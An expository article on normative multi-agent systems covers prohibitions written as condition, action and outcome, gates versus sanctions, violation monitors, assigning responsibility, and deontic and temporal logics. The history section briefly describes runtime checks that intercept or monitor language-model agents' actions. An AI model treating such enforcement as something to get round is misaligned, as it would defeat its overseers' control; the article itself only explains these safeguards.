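# Norms as forbidden actions in multi-agent systems: how to state them and check them at runtime

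## Background: agents, actions, states and norms

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or machines that act in a shared environment, each choosing its own actions to pursue its own goals. Its members, called agents, may be warehouse robots, trading programs, driverless cars or assistants built on language models, and people may act alongside them. A normative multi-agent system also has norms, which are explicit rules that classify behaviour as compliant or violating, and that agents can break. Many norms are prohibitions, such as a ban on boarding a train without a ticket. Such a prohibition is useful only if it is worded precisely enough for a computer to apply and there is some way to tell whether an agent has broken it while the system runs. Computer scientists have worked on these two problems since the early 1990s.

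### Why the rules come from outside

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, explained why it is often unrealistic to have one person program a whole group of robots, even though this would be the simplest way to stop them from getting in each other's way. A project at Stanford planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually, so no single person would control them all. Robots would also come and go, and nobody wants to rewrite every program whenever one arrives. Even a programmer with full control would still have to work out how all the programs interact.

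One could instead let everyone program as they please and settle conflicts as they arise, through either a central controller or negotiation between the robots concerned. Shoham and Tennenholtz worried that, without any constraints in advance, requests may overwhelm the controller or the robots may have to negotiate at every step, though they did not object to either method as such. They proposed a "social law", a restriction that every programmer respects and can rely on the others to respect. For example, if each robot keeps to the right of the path, robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

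They studied how restrictive such a law should be, using robots on an n by n grid. Their first traffic law sends every robot along one snaking route through the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a nearby cell. The second law assumes that robots can sense their immediate neighbours. It works roughly like a system of one-way streets with first-come priority at junctions. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that takes t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n steps in traffic. This law also prevents collisions, while letting each robot plan its own route.

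Social laws in this sense depend on every agent obeying them, which is hard to ensure when strangers supply the agents. Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (2008), assume that agents are autonomous, meaning that they pursue their own objectives, and heterogeneous, meaning that outsiders may not know their internal states and operations. For example, the operator of an open marketplace cannot read a visiting trading program's code or prove that it will follow the rules, but can regulate its observable behaviour.

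### States, actions and runs

A state is the condition of the system at one moment, usually given as a list of the facts that hold. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) includes a diagram in which three circles, labelled q0, q1 and q2, represent states, and arrows represent the steps that the system can take. The system starts in q0 and can move to either q1 or q2. From each of these, it can return to q0.

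A run is a complete path along the arrows, and it never ends because every state has at least one arrow leading out of it. One run alternates forever between q0 and q1, and another visits q1 once and then alternates between q0 and q2. The diagram shows which runs are possible, but not which one will occur. Anyone watching a live system sees only a prefix, the finite beginning of a run. A norm divides the runs into compliant and non-compliant ones. In the example of Bulling and colleagues, the only compliant run alternates between q0 and q1, so the norm amounts to a ban on ever entering q2.

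Applying a norm about forbidden actions requires information about who did what, which the arrows in this diagram do not record. A fuller transition therefore consists of a state, the joint action taken in it, and the resulting state. The joint action is the combination of what all the agents do in the same step. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in their survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), define the available joint actions as all the combinations of the agents' individual options. The number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. A robot in the middle of Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid has five options: it can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. Two such robots have 25 joint actions, and ten have nearly ten million.

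The result of an agent's action often depends on what other agents do. Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of a car turning left at an intersection, which may complete the turn or end up in a collision. A model can specify what every other car does, which is exact but laborious, or it can list both outcomes as possible, which is easy but not very informative. They suggested a middle course, in which the model predicts the outcome by assuming that certain traffic rules are in force.

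Individual actions have a standard description too. The action precondition gives what must hold for the action to be possible, and the effect gives what the action makes true or false in the next state. Dastani and colleagues describe a passenger at an underground station with three actions:

| Action | What must hold beforehand | Fact added | Fact deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | not on the platform | on the platform | not on the platform |
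| Buy a ticket | has no ticket | has a ticket | has no ticket |
| Embark | on the platform, not in the train | in the train, not on the platform | on the platform, not in the train |

Anything the effect leaves out stays as it was. Suppose the passenger starts outside the station with no ticket, and enters. The action is possible because entering only requires that the passenger is not yet on the platform. In the next state, the passenger is on the platform and still has no ticket.

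Lacking a ticket does not prevent a passenger from entering, but it makes entering a violation. An action precondition must hold for an action to be possible, while a norm condition must hold for it to be forbidden. The two are easy to confuse because both describe the state before the action. If the designer had made "has a ticket" a precondition of entering, no passenger could enter without one, and a norm forbidding it would be redundant.

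### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what agents must do (obligations), must not do (prohibitions) and may do (permissions). An obligation can be rewritten as a prohibition, and vice versa. For example, an obligation to hold a ticket on the platform is a prohibition on being there without one. A long tradition, which the Journal of Applied Logics survey traces to the logicians Anderson and Kanger, builds on this by reading "this is obligatory" as "its absence necessarily implies a violation".

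An agent cannot violate a permission, because it is free to perform the permitted action or not. Explicit permissions mostly serve as exceptions. For example, a general ban on using private personal data may include a permission to use it in a particular case.

Most actions, such as sitting on a station bench, fall under no rule. The usual convention is that agents may do whatever the norms do not forbid. Formal work often adopts this convention without saying so, by listing the violating states or transitions and treating all others as compliant. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) calls the convention permissive closure and connects it with G. H. von Wright's (1963) notion of weak permission. Under the alternative, prohibitive closure, agents may do only what has been expressly allowed. The paper recommends permissive closure for acts such as walking or sitting,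 and prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing certain user information.

Software for controlling language-model agents sometimes uses the stricter default. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a program that intercepts an agent's actions before they affect anything outside. FORGE releases an action only if the policy yields a permission for it and no denial, so an action that no rule covers is blocked unless the policy includes a blanket permission. The default matters most in cases that the norms' author forgot. In such cases, permissive closure may let a harmful action through, while prohibitive closure may block a harmless one, which is annoying but tends to get noticed.

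All the norms so far are regulative, meaning they tell agents what to do or avoid. A constitutive norm defines an institutional fact, which exists only because rules create it. On a trading site, for example, clicking "confirm" (a brute fact) counts as a sale (an institutional fact). In *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026), several agents share a store of documents, and a passage that passes review counts as validated knowledge. The same system also has regulative norms, which restrict the notifications it may send.

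Whether an agent has broken a regulative norm can depend entirely on a constitutive norm. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a social media platform that bans explicit content and counts images of female nipples as explicit. Together, the two rules prohibit videos that teach women to examine themselves for breast cancer. The activists in the example who post such images anyway are contesting the definition of explicit content.

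A designer can also write a prohibition as a constitutive norm, by treating "a violation has occurred" as another institutional fact. In the station program of Dastani and colleagues, being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation, and the program checks for this again after every action.

### Gates and ticket inspectors

A station can install gates that open only for people with tickets, or it can leave the platform open and send inspectors at random to fine those without. The gates are an example of regimentation, which makes a violation impossible. The fine is a sanction, a consequence of a violation that the agent was free to commit. Dastani and colleagues use both in the same program, which fines passengers ten euros for entering the platform without a ticket and makes boarding without one impossible.

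Regimentation leaves no violations to deal with, but it also prevents agents from breaking a rule when they should. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. Regimenting the speed limit would make this impossible. The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but Slavkovik and colleagues argue that listing constraints for every situation is feasible only in small, controlled environments. They add that it is tempting to turn norms into hard constraints when an activity moves online, because constraints are much easier to impose there, and that doing so can violate people's basic rights.

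Sanctions also have weaknesses, and the same paper gives examples. One taxi speeds on an empty road to save time, hoping nobody notices. Another car always speeds because its owner is rich and wants everyone to know that fines do not matter to him. A sanction also comes after the violation, which is too late if the harm is permanent. Regimentation therefore seems most attractive where a violation would do irreversible damage and legitimate exceptions are rare, and much less attractive for an ordinary speed limit.

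Sanctions also depend on detecting violations. If inspectors check one passenger in ten and the fine is ten euros, travelling without a ticket costs one euro on average, so a passenger may stop buying tickets. Inspectors have to find violations wherever they happen, whereas a gate checks tickets at one place, before the action. The component that detects violations is called a monitor. It observes a run and reports a verdict on whether an agent has broken a norm. The verdict can be "violated", "satisfied" or "inconclusive".

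The station program avoids the difficulty by assuming that the system can observe everything the agents do in their shared environment. Bulling and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They describe two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite directions, under a norm that gives priority to the car coming from the right. A monitor may be able to detect only that some car is in the narrow stretch, not which one. It then cannot determine whether the driver respected the other's priority, and no system of fines can solve that problem.

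### A short history

Shoham and Tennenholtz first presented their general model of social laws in 1992. In the 2000s researchers developed logics for normative systems and languages for specifying and programming them. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues reviewed many of these in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). OperA attached norms to roles within an organisation, whose goals individual agents might ignore or even rebel against. InstAL attached norms to events, while ISLANDER and its companion platform AMELI relied wholly on regimentation, so that agents could never break a norm. The middleware S-MOISE+ allowed violations but had no built-in response to them, a gap that Dastani and colleagues set out to fill in 2008 with their programming language. Bulling and colleagues studied imperfect monitors in 2013, and *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*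 (2015) dealt with monitors that miss some of the agents' actions. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), enforcement for language-model agents consists less of punishment after the act than of guidance beforehand and self-correction. Several groups have nevertheless returned to checking agents from outside. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let users write rules that apply just before an agent acts, such as a rule that asks for confirmation when a bank transfer would go to someone outside the family. *VIGIL* (2026) checks the order of an agent's steps, such as whether a file passed validation before the agent handed it on. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) the norms are plain sentences in the agents' prompts, and the agents report one another. The simplest version removes every agent that another agent reports, and a removed agent earns nothing from then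 on.

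## Writing a norm as a forbidden action with a condition and an outcome

Anyone writing a prohibition has to decide when it applies, which actions it covers, and which outcomes make those actions forbidden. A ban on entering the platform without a ticket applies to passengers who have no ticket and covers the action of entering, whatever the outcome. A rule against leaving a door open concerns only the outcome, so any action that leaves the door open breaks it.

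Both rules can be written as a triple (C, F, O), where C is the norm condition, F is the set of forbidden actions, and O is the forbidden outcome. A transition from state s by action a to state s′ violates the norm if C holds in s, a belongs to F, and O holds in s′. If a part does not matter, the person writing the norm gives it a value that excludes nothing. In the ticket rule, C is "has no ticket", F contains only "enter", and O is true of every state. In the door rule, C is true of every state, F contains every action, and O is "the door is open".

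When several agents act at once, the action a is a joint action, and a ban on one agent's action covers every joint action that includes it. Suppose two passengers can each enter, buy a ticket or wait. They have nine joint actions, and a ban on one passenger entering covers three of them.

An agent that knows the current state can check C and F before it acts. It can check O only by predicting the result, and a monitor may have to wait for the result. The form also covers only one transition at a time, so a rule with a deadline, such as returning a book within two weeks, needs additional mechanisms.

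### Published versions

Most published versions use only some of the three parts. *Big, but not unruly* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak, 2014) defines a normative system as a map that lists, for each state and agent, the actions the agent may not perform there. Each entry is a triple in which C holds in a single state and O is always true.

Their example shows why different agents may need different bans. A group has two tasks, and each agent must work on exactly one of them. Task 1 succeeds if 80–90% of the agents choose it, and task 2 succeeds if 20–60% do, so both succeed only if the agents split exactly 80 to 20. Suppose 60% of the agents can coordinate and see what the others do. If the other 40% all choose task 2, task 1 fails regardless of what the coordinated agents do. The solution is to forbid half of that 40%, or 20% of all agents, from choosing task 2. If they comply, the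 coordinated agents can always bring the split to 80 to 20. Pedersen and colleagues also let the designer restrict the map to the agents who are expected to comply, which shows what a norm achieves when only some agents obey it.

In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Natalia Criado and Jose Such write a norm as a modality (obligation or prohibition), a condition and an action. Their example forbids robots to move into an office that another robot occupies. The condition and action contain variables for robots and offices, so this one norm produces a separate ban for each occupied office. The norm has no outcome clause, but its action partly fills that role by naming the office where the robot will end up.

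Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, added norms and sanctions to a model in which agents act simultaneously. Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, restate such a norm, in simplified form, as a condition, a set of joint actions and a set of sanctions. In their example, two agents each choose a or b, and the system switches between two states only when their choices match. The norm applies in every state and attaches a fine to the joint actions ab and ba, so it penalises a failure to cooperate. To implement the norm, Galimullin and colleagues make a copy of each state in which "fine" is true and redirect mismatched choices to these copies. From a copy, the agents can still reach the other original state by making matching choices.

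The system adds the sanctions in this triple because a violation has occurred, so they are distinct from a forbidden outcome, which is part of what makes a transition a violation.

In another family of norms, F contains every action, and only the states before and after matter. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2004) describes DALMAS, a design for multi-agent systems in which agents take turns to act. In its example, robots collect nuclear waste on a grid, and each robot is at the centre of a protected area of nine squares. One norm forbids any move by either of two robots that takes their areas from no overlap (the condition) to an overlap of two or three squares (the outcome).

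Hjelmblom, in *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations*, worked out systematically which norms of this kind are possible. Take any fact, such as whether a door is open. A transition can leave the door open, leave it closed, open it or close it. A norm may forbid any combination of these four, which makes 16 combinations. One of them forbids nothing, and seven are useless because they forbid every action whenever the door is open, or whenever it is closed. The other eight are sensible rules:

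| Forbidden transitions | The rule in words |
|---|---|
| closed to open | Do not open the door |
| open to closed | Do not close the door |
| open to open | If the door is open, close it |
| closed to closed | If the door is closed, open it |
| closed to open, open to open | The door must be closed afterwards |
| open to closed, closed to closed | The door must be open afterwards |
| closed to open, open to closed | Leave the door as it is |
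| open to open, closed to closed | Open the door if it is closed, and close it if it is open |

Odelstad and Boman's version had six of these rules and lacked "if the door is open, close it" and its counterpart for a closed door. Some rules need more than one triple. For example, "leave the door as it is" combines a ban on opening a closed door with a ban on closing an open one.

### Three robots and six offices

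In Criado and Such's example, robots attend to requests in six offices, labelled a to f, and corridors connect some of the offices. A robot's only action is to move along a corridor to another office, and it must do so at every step. The norm is meant to prevent collisions. Some corridors have no camera, but we assume for now that the monitor sees every move.

Robot r1 starts in office a, r2 in d and r3 in e. The table shows how the norm applies to two steps and whether each robot ends the step in the same office as another robot.

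| Step | Move | Destination before the move | Norm against entering an occupied office | Shares an office afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 from a to b | empty | complied | no |
| 1 | r2 from d to a | occupied by r1 | violated | yes, with r3 |
| 1 | r3 from e to a | occupied by r1 | violated | yes, with r2 |
| 2 | r1 from b to c | empty | complied | no |
| 2 | r2 from a to e | empty | complied | no |
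| 2 | r3 from a to b | occupied by r1 | violated | no |

Criado and Such mention only the two violations in step 1, but their definition, read literally, also makes r3's move in step 2 a violation, because r1 is still in b when the step begins.

The designer could have replaced this entry norm with a sharing norm, which forbids the result of two robots ending a step in the same office. The robots break the sharing norm only in step 1, when r2 and r3 both end up in office a. They don't break it in step 2, because r1 leaves office b as r3 arrives and each robot ends up alone.

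Each norm allows a kind of collision that the other forbids. Since every robot has to move in every step, an office's occupant has always left by the end of the step. Two robots can therefore end up in the same office only by entering it together, and the entry norm does not forbid that if the office was empty. In step 1, r2 and r3 violated the entry norm only because r1 was already in office a. The sharing norm allows two robots in neighbouring offices to swap places, because each ends up alone, even though they may collide in the corridor. The entry norm forbids both of those moves. A designer who wants to prevent both kinds of collision needs both norms, or a more detailed model in which a move takes several steps.

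### Turning an outcome into a condition

An outcome clause makes compliance harder because the agent has to know an action's result before taking it. Sometimes the norm's author can replace the clause with a condition on the state before the action. This always works if only one agent acts at a time and each action has exactly one result. The state s and the action a then determine s′, so "O will hold after a" is a condition on s.

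If O is a list of facts that must all hold, the author can drop any fact that the action makes true, since it is certain to hold afterwards. The author moves any fact that the action does not change into the condition, because it will hold afterwards only if it already holds. If the action makes any of the facts false, the action can never violate the norm.

A norm might forbid boarding a train with the outcome "in the train and has no ticket". Boarding puts the passenger in the train, so the norm doesn't need to state that part of the outcome. Boarding doesn't change whether the passenger has a ticket, so "has no ticket" becomes the condition. The new norm forbids passengers without a ticket from boarding, and it is violated in the same cases as the old one.

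In DALMAS the computer can do this by brute force. Odelstad and Boman treat an action as a function that takes an agent and a state and returns the next state. The program works out the result of each available move, removes the moves that lead to a forbidden result, and picks the one the robot prefers from the rest. One can also do the calculation by hand for the norm about protected areas. Suppose a robot is about to move one square east and its area does not yet overlap with another robot's. The move creates an overlap of two or three squares exactly when the other robot is three columns to the east and no more than one row away. This condition depends only on the current positions, so the robot can check it before moving.

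The calculation assumes that the other robot stays where it is. If both can move in the same step, two robots in the same row and four columns apart may move towards each other and end up with an overlap of three squares, although neither move alone would have caused any overlap. The condition can also be too strict. If the robots are three columns apart and both move east, the distance between them does not change and their areas do not overlap, but the condition forbids the robot behind from moving.

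Suppose one robot is in office a, another is in office f, and office b, which has a corridor to each, is empty. The first robot can enter b alone without harm, but if both robots enter at once, they share the office, which is harmful. The state beforehand and the first robot's action are the same in both cases, so no condition on that state can separate the harmless move from the harmful one.

One remedy is to make F a set of joint actions, here every joint action that sends two robots into the same office. This gives the right verdicts as long as the state and the joint action together determine the result. But the set may be very large, and a robot cannot check it without knowing what the others are about to do.

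Another option is to forbid robots to enter any office that another robot could reach in the same step. Each robot can check this in advance, but then neither may enter b, although one of them could do so safely. A priority rule is less restrictive. Only the robot with the higher number has to stay out, so the other may enter, and each still knows what it may do. However, b stays empty for a step if the robot with priority goes elsewhere.

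Criado and Such's language can also describe interactions between actions directly, by giving an action a concurrent condition that lists actions other agents must, or must not, perform at the same time. The "move" action in their example has no such condition, which is why two robots can enter an office together. Adding one would make joint entry impossible in the model rather than a violation, because concurrent conditions belong to the description of actions and have no counterpart in the norms.

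The outcome may also depend on chance, even when the joint action is fixed. In a model that leaves out the other cars, Shoham and Tennenholtz's car turning left may complete the turn or collide. The designer could forbid every turn that might end in a collision, but this would rule out nearly all left turns at busy junctions. If the norm applies only when a collision happens, two drivers who behave identically may get different verdicts. Forbidding only turns whose collision risk exceeds a set limit avoids both problems, but it requires probabilities that the designer may not have.

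### Who broke the norm?

The entry norm is about what a particular robot does, so a monitor can identify which robot violated it. The sharing norm only specifies which transitions are bad. If two robots enter an empty office together, the monitor can report a violation but cannot determine which robot is responsible.

Under the strict test used in many logics of agency, an agent brings about a result only if its own choice guaranteed that result, whatever the others did, and the result was not inevitable. If both robots could have gone elsewhere, neither guaranteed that they would share the office. Neither is therefore responsible on its own under this test, but the pair is, because their two moves together guaranteed it.

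Under a more familiar test, an agent is responsible if the result would not have occurred had it acted differently. Both robots are responsible under this test, because either could have prevented the sharing by going elsewhere. The test can give odd results when more agents take part than the violation requires. The Journal of Applied Logics survey gives the example of a ban on more than three schoolchildren entering a shop together. If four enter, each is responsible, because the other three would have been allowed in without her. But if a fifth child joins them, none is responsible, because four would still have been too many.

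One could also hold everyone who took part responsible. This rule is simple and gives sensible answers about the children, who can see one another, but it is harsher on a robot that could not have known another was heading for the same office.

Sergot (2008), in *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems*, distinguishes system norms from agent-specific norms. System norms express the designer's view of which behaviour of the whole system is acceptable. Agent-specific norms guide individual agents, and each agent's program is supposed to take them into account. Sergot's formal language can also attribute a feature of a transition, such as its being a violation, to the particular agent or group whose actions caused it. The sharing norm makes sense as a system norm. The designer can then add agent-specific norms, such as the entry norm and a priority rule, so that whenever two robots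 share an office, at least one of them has broken a rule it could have followed.

The designer must also decide which agent a sanction applies to. In Galimullin and colleagues' example, "fine" is a fact about the state and doesn't indicate which of the two agents has to pay. To fine only one, a designer would need a separate fact for each agent and a reason to choose between them. Criado and Such don't address this question, noting that they aim to monitor norms, not to determine whether agents are responsible for violating them.

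### Mistakes in writing the norm

Writing a norm as an action precondition changes which actions are possible in the model. In Criado and Such's example, a robot can move if it is in the starting office and a corridor leads to the destination. Suppose the designer wants to forbid robots to enter occupied offices and adds "the destination is empty" to these preconditions. The model now treats such moves as impossible, though real robots can still make them. The robots also can't take even the first step in the model. r2 starts in d and can reach only a and e, which are both occupied. Since every robot must act in every step, no joint action is possible.

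A norm that names an action fails when another action has the same effect. A ban on the "delete" command does not stop a program from overwriting a file with an empty one. Here it is better to forbid the outcome, for instance by forbidding any action that erases the file's contents. DALMAS-type norms avoid the problem because they cover all actions. But sometimes the action matters regardless of its outcome. A seller's lie about a car may do no damage if the buyer does not believe it, but a marketplace may still want to forbid it.

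Outcome norms can be unfair to agents that could not foresee the outcome. A DALMAS robot can foresee it, because the robot takes its turn alone and the program can compute the result of each move. But when a robot enters an empty office at the same moment as another, it could not have known that the other would be there. Penalising it may still be worthwhile if it could have been more careful, for example by announcing where it was going. If it could not, the penalty cannot improve its behaviour, and the designer would do better to write a condition that the robot can check.

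### Leaving something permitted

At the start of the office example, r2 cannot avoid breaking the entry norm, because it has to move and can reach only a and e, both of which the norm forbids. Criado and Such point out that cases like this can help reveal faults in a norm's design. They add that the agent may have put itself in that position. For example, a driver may be allowed to overtake but then be unable to finish without exceeding the speed limit. A designer might reasonably excuse r2, which started out in d, but not the driver.

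Pedersen and colleagues rule out such cases by definition, requiring every agent to have at least one legal action in every state. Galimullin and colleagues use the term "reasonableness" for a similar assumption, that agents always have an available action. This assumption holds in their treatment of regimentation because a blocked joint action remains available and leaves the system in the same state.

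The requirement is easy to break by accident, for example with an order to open a door that is already open. If leaving the door open and closing it both count as disobeying, every action is forbidden. This is one of the seven useless combinations that Hjelmblom discarded. Odelstad and Boman avoid it by interpreting an order to bring something about as a ban on actions that leave it false, so leaving the door open is enough.

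Norms that are harmless separately can also forbid every action when combined. Two of the rules for the waste-collecting robots are that areas may never overlap by all nine squares, and that a robot whose area overlaps with another's by six squares must move so that they still overlap by at least four. Neighbouring robots in the same row or column overlap by six. With two robots on a large grid, the one that has to move can always step sideways, which leaves an overlap of four. But if it has one robot directly to its east and another directly to its north, all four of its possible moves are forbidden. Moving east or north would make its area coincide with a neighbour's, moving west would reduce the overlap with the eastern robot to three, and moving south would do the same with the northern one. Allowing the robot to stay put would solve the problem, since both overlaps would remain at six.

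Hjelmblom acknowledges that an inconsistent set of norms may leave an agent with no permitted action. The framework does not specify what should happen then, because the right response depends heavily on the application. For example, a warehouse robot could stop and wait for help, but doing so would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

With outcome norms and several agents, it is unclear what it means for an agent to have a permitted action. Under the sharing norm, the three robots can comply in the first step if, for example, r1 goes to b, r2 to a and r3 to f. But r2 cannot guarantee compliance by itself, because r3 might also go to a, and r1 might also go to e. A designer could require only that some compliant joint action exists, which is enough if the robots can coordinate. If they cannot, each robot needs an action that complies whatever the others do. The entry norm does not meet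 even the weaker requirement here, because r2 breaks it wherever it goes.

A rule that makes every robot stand still forever leaves each robot one permitted action, so it satisfies Pedersen and colleagues' requirement, but no robot would get any work done. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, consider a social law useful if agents that obey it can achieve their goals. Among the useful laws, they look for minimal ones, which constrain the agents as little as possible. They do so because an agent's goals or abilities may change later, and an agent with more freedom can adapt without interfering with the others. By this standard, the cautious rule that keeps both robots out of b is worse than the priority rule, if both rules prevent collisions.

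### Norms about states alone

A simpler approach is to list the forbidden states and ignore actions. The Journal of Applied Logics survey calls such norms state-based, and its example is a ban on more than eight people being in a lift at once. In the general form, C is true of every state, F contains every action, and O is the forbidden state of affairs. The sharing norm is state-based.

State-based norms suit situations that matter regardless of how they arose. A car without insurance is a problem whether the owner cancelled the policy or forgot to renew it. These norms also take less information to monitor, because the monitor does not have to identify who did what.

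This is a disadvantage when the designer wants to find the culprit. If nine people are in the lift, the designer cannot tell from the state whether one of them squeezed in last or they all entered together. The state also does not show when a violation began. A passenger who spends ten steps on the platform without a ticket is in a forbidden state ten times, but entered it only once. If each violation carries a fine, it matters a great deal whether this should count as one violation or ten. To count it once, the designer can use Hjelmblom's "do not open the door" pattern, which forbids only the change from compliant to non-compliant.

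Recording the last action as part of the state turns a norm about actions into one about states. Hjelmblom uses this method to forbid a named action. "The robot may not move east" becomes "the robot may not be in a state in which its last action was to move east". But for two robots with five options each, recording the last joint action can multiply the number of states by up to 25. Galimullin and colleagues record only whether the last step led to a fine, so their two states become four.

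## Choosing a logic, and adding triggers and deadlines

A person can apply a triple (C, F, O) by hand, but a program that checks the prohibition, or a proof that a system respects it, needs a language in which every expression has an exact meaning. Computer scientists mostly use one of a few logics, which differ in how they represent actions and time.

One rule is enough to compare the logics: at night, a robot may not go through the front door of an office building and leave it open. The norm condition is "night", the forbidden action is "pass" (going through the door), and the forbidden outcome is "open". The robot does not fully control the outcome, because someone else may close the door in the same step. All the logics use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and → for "if … then".

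### Marking the violation

Anderson's reduction defines "forbidden" using a violation atom V, a proposition that is true in states where an agent has broken a norm. "φ is forbidden" becomes □(φ → V), where φ describes a state and □ means "necessarily". States where V is true are bad but possible, so agents can still break the norm.

Counts-as rules turn this idea into a program. The rule "φ ⇒ V in context C" means that φ counts as a violation when C holds. In the station program of Dastani and colleagues, one such rule makes it a violation to be on the platform without a ticket. After each action, the program updates the facts and applies the counts-as rules until nothing new follows. If this produces a violation that the designer wants to make impossible, the program blocks the action. Otherwise it adds any sanctions.

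The program recomputes violations each time, but it adds sanctions to the ordinary facts, where they stay. A passenger who enters without a ticket and then buys one is therefore no longer in violation but still has the fine. A second offence doesn't add another fine, because "fined ten euros" can only be true or false. To fine repeat offenders twice, a designer needs a separate fact for each offence.

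A counts-as rule applies to a single state, but the door rule concerns two states and the action between them. The designer therefore has to store facts about the earlier state and the action, which gives the rule {it was night, the robot just passed, open} ⇒ {V}. Dastani and colleagues cover only norms about states and leave norms about actions to future work.

### Actions as operators

Dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs, includes actions in its formulas. If α is an action, [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible way of performing α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, define "α is forbidden" as [α]V, where V means that a violation has occurred. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, which is equivalent to ⟨α⟩¬V, and obligatory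 if not doing it is forbidden.

The door rule becomes:

night → [pass](open → V)

If it is night now, then in every state that passing can lead to, an open door means a violation. Suppose that passing sometimes leaves the door open and sometimes does not. Then [pass]V is false, because one of the results contains no violation. Passing is therefore permitted under Meyer and colleagues' definition, which forbids an action only if every possible result contains a violation. The door rule still marks each bad result, because the condition that the door is open is inside the formula. A designer who wants to ban every action that might turn out badly could use ⟨α⟩V instead.

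The definition also makes every impossible action forbidden. If a robot cannot pass because the door is locked, passing has no results to check, so [pass]V is true by default and passing counts as forbidden, even though no norm mentions locked doors. This does not affect a monitor, since the robot cannot pass anyway, but it would confuse anyone who asked the system for a list of forbidden actions.

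Dynamic logic handles combined actions well. If α is forbidden, so is doing α and β at the same time. Philosophers call this the penitent's paradox, because someone who may not commit a crime also may not commit the crime and do penance. Designers want this result for joint actions, since a ban on one robot's action should cover every joint action that includes it. For sequences, a ban on "copy the file, then publish it" means only that publishing is forbidden after copying, so copying by itself remains permitted.

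Dastani and colleagues use a version of dynamic logic to prove that nobody in their program can board a train without a ticket. They show that if a passenger is outside the station and has no ticket, then [enter; embark]⊥. The semicolon means "followed by" and ⊥ is a statement that is never true, so the formula means that the passenger cannot complete the sequence. Neither action provides a ticket, so completing both would put the passenger on the train without one. Under the program's rules, this is a regimented violation, and an axiom excludes every state that contains such a violation.

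The main limitation is that these formulas are hypothetical. They describe what would follow if an agent performed an action, but Meyer and colleagues note that their logic cannot express that the agent actually performed it. Checking a record of past behaviour requires a logic about runs.

### Time as a sequence of states

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run one state at a time. It has four main operators for the present and future, and many authors add two for the past. Each operator has a letter in the literature, but the words are easier to read.

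| Operator | Letter | When it is true at a given state of a run |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | X | φ holds in the following state |
| always φ | G | φ holds now and in every later state |
| eventually φ | F | φ holds now or in some later state |
| φ until ψ | U | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds in every state before that |
| previous φ | X⁻¹ | there is a preceding state, and φ held in it |
| φ since ψ | S | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held in every state after that |

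LTL has no symbols for actions, so designers add an atom that records what has just happened. The Journal of Applied Logics survey uses done(a, i) for "agent i has just performed action a". A robot r breaks the door rule at some point in a run if this formula is true at the start:

eventually (night ∧ next (done(pass, r) ∧ open))

With a past operator, the designer can instead describe the state in which the violation appears:

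done(pass, r) ∧ open ∧ previous night

The past operators add no expressive power to LTL, according to the survey, but they suit a monitor because it can evaluate the second formula from the run so far. Both formulas also check the norm condition at the right moment, which is when the robot passes. If the robot passes in the last step of the night, it has violated the norm even if it is dawn when the open door is observed.

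An LTL formula describes one run at a time, so it cannot express that the robot had another option. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express this with the operator "on some continuation", and alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can do so with "this group has a strategy to ensure". ATL is useful for norms on groups, where the designer wants to know whether the group could have complied whatever the other agents did.

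### Norms that an action can repair

Designers often add norms to a system that is already running, and some norms stop applying once an agent makes a repair. *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change* (Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, 2016) presents a logic that covers both cases. It writes a norm as (φ, +v, R), where φ is a condition, v is a violation atom and R is a set of repair actions. Once the norm is added, v is true in every state where φ holds, until someone performs an action in R. The model does not represent who acts, and it assumes that every action is always possible and has exactly one result.

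Their example is a station with two states, outside and inside. The new norm is (station, +v, {buy a subscription}), so being inside is a violation until the traveller buys a subscription. To add it, Knobbout and colleagues make two copies of each state, an active one where the norm still applies and a repaired one where it does not. Of the four states, only the active copy of "inside" contains v. Entering or leaving the station doesn't change which kind of copy the traveller is in, but buying a subscription moves the traveller from an active copy to a repaired one.

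A traveller who starts outside therefore violates the norm by entering, unless they buy a subscription first. A traveller who is already inside when the norm takes effect violates it immediately, without doing anything. The subscription also lasts forever, because no action leads back to the active copies.

A second kind of norm, (T, φ, +v, R), adds a set T of trigger actions. The system starts in a repaired copy, so adding the norm never changes the current state, and each trigger action moves it to an active copy. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller who is in the station after failing to check in is in violation until they leave. The door rule almost fits this form. The trigger is passing, the condition is "night and open", and every other action is a repair, so v can be true only immediately after a pass. But "night" is evaluated in the state after the action, so this version misses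 a robot that passes just before dawn.

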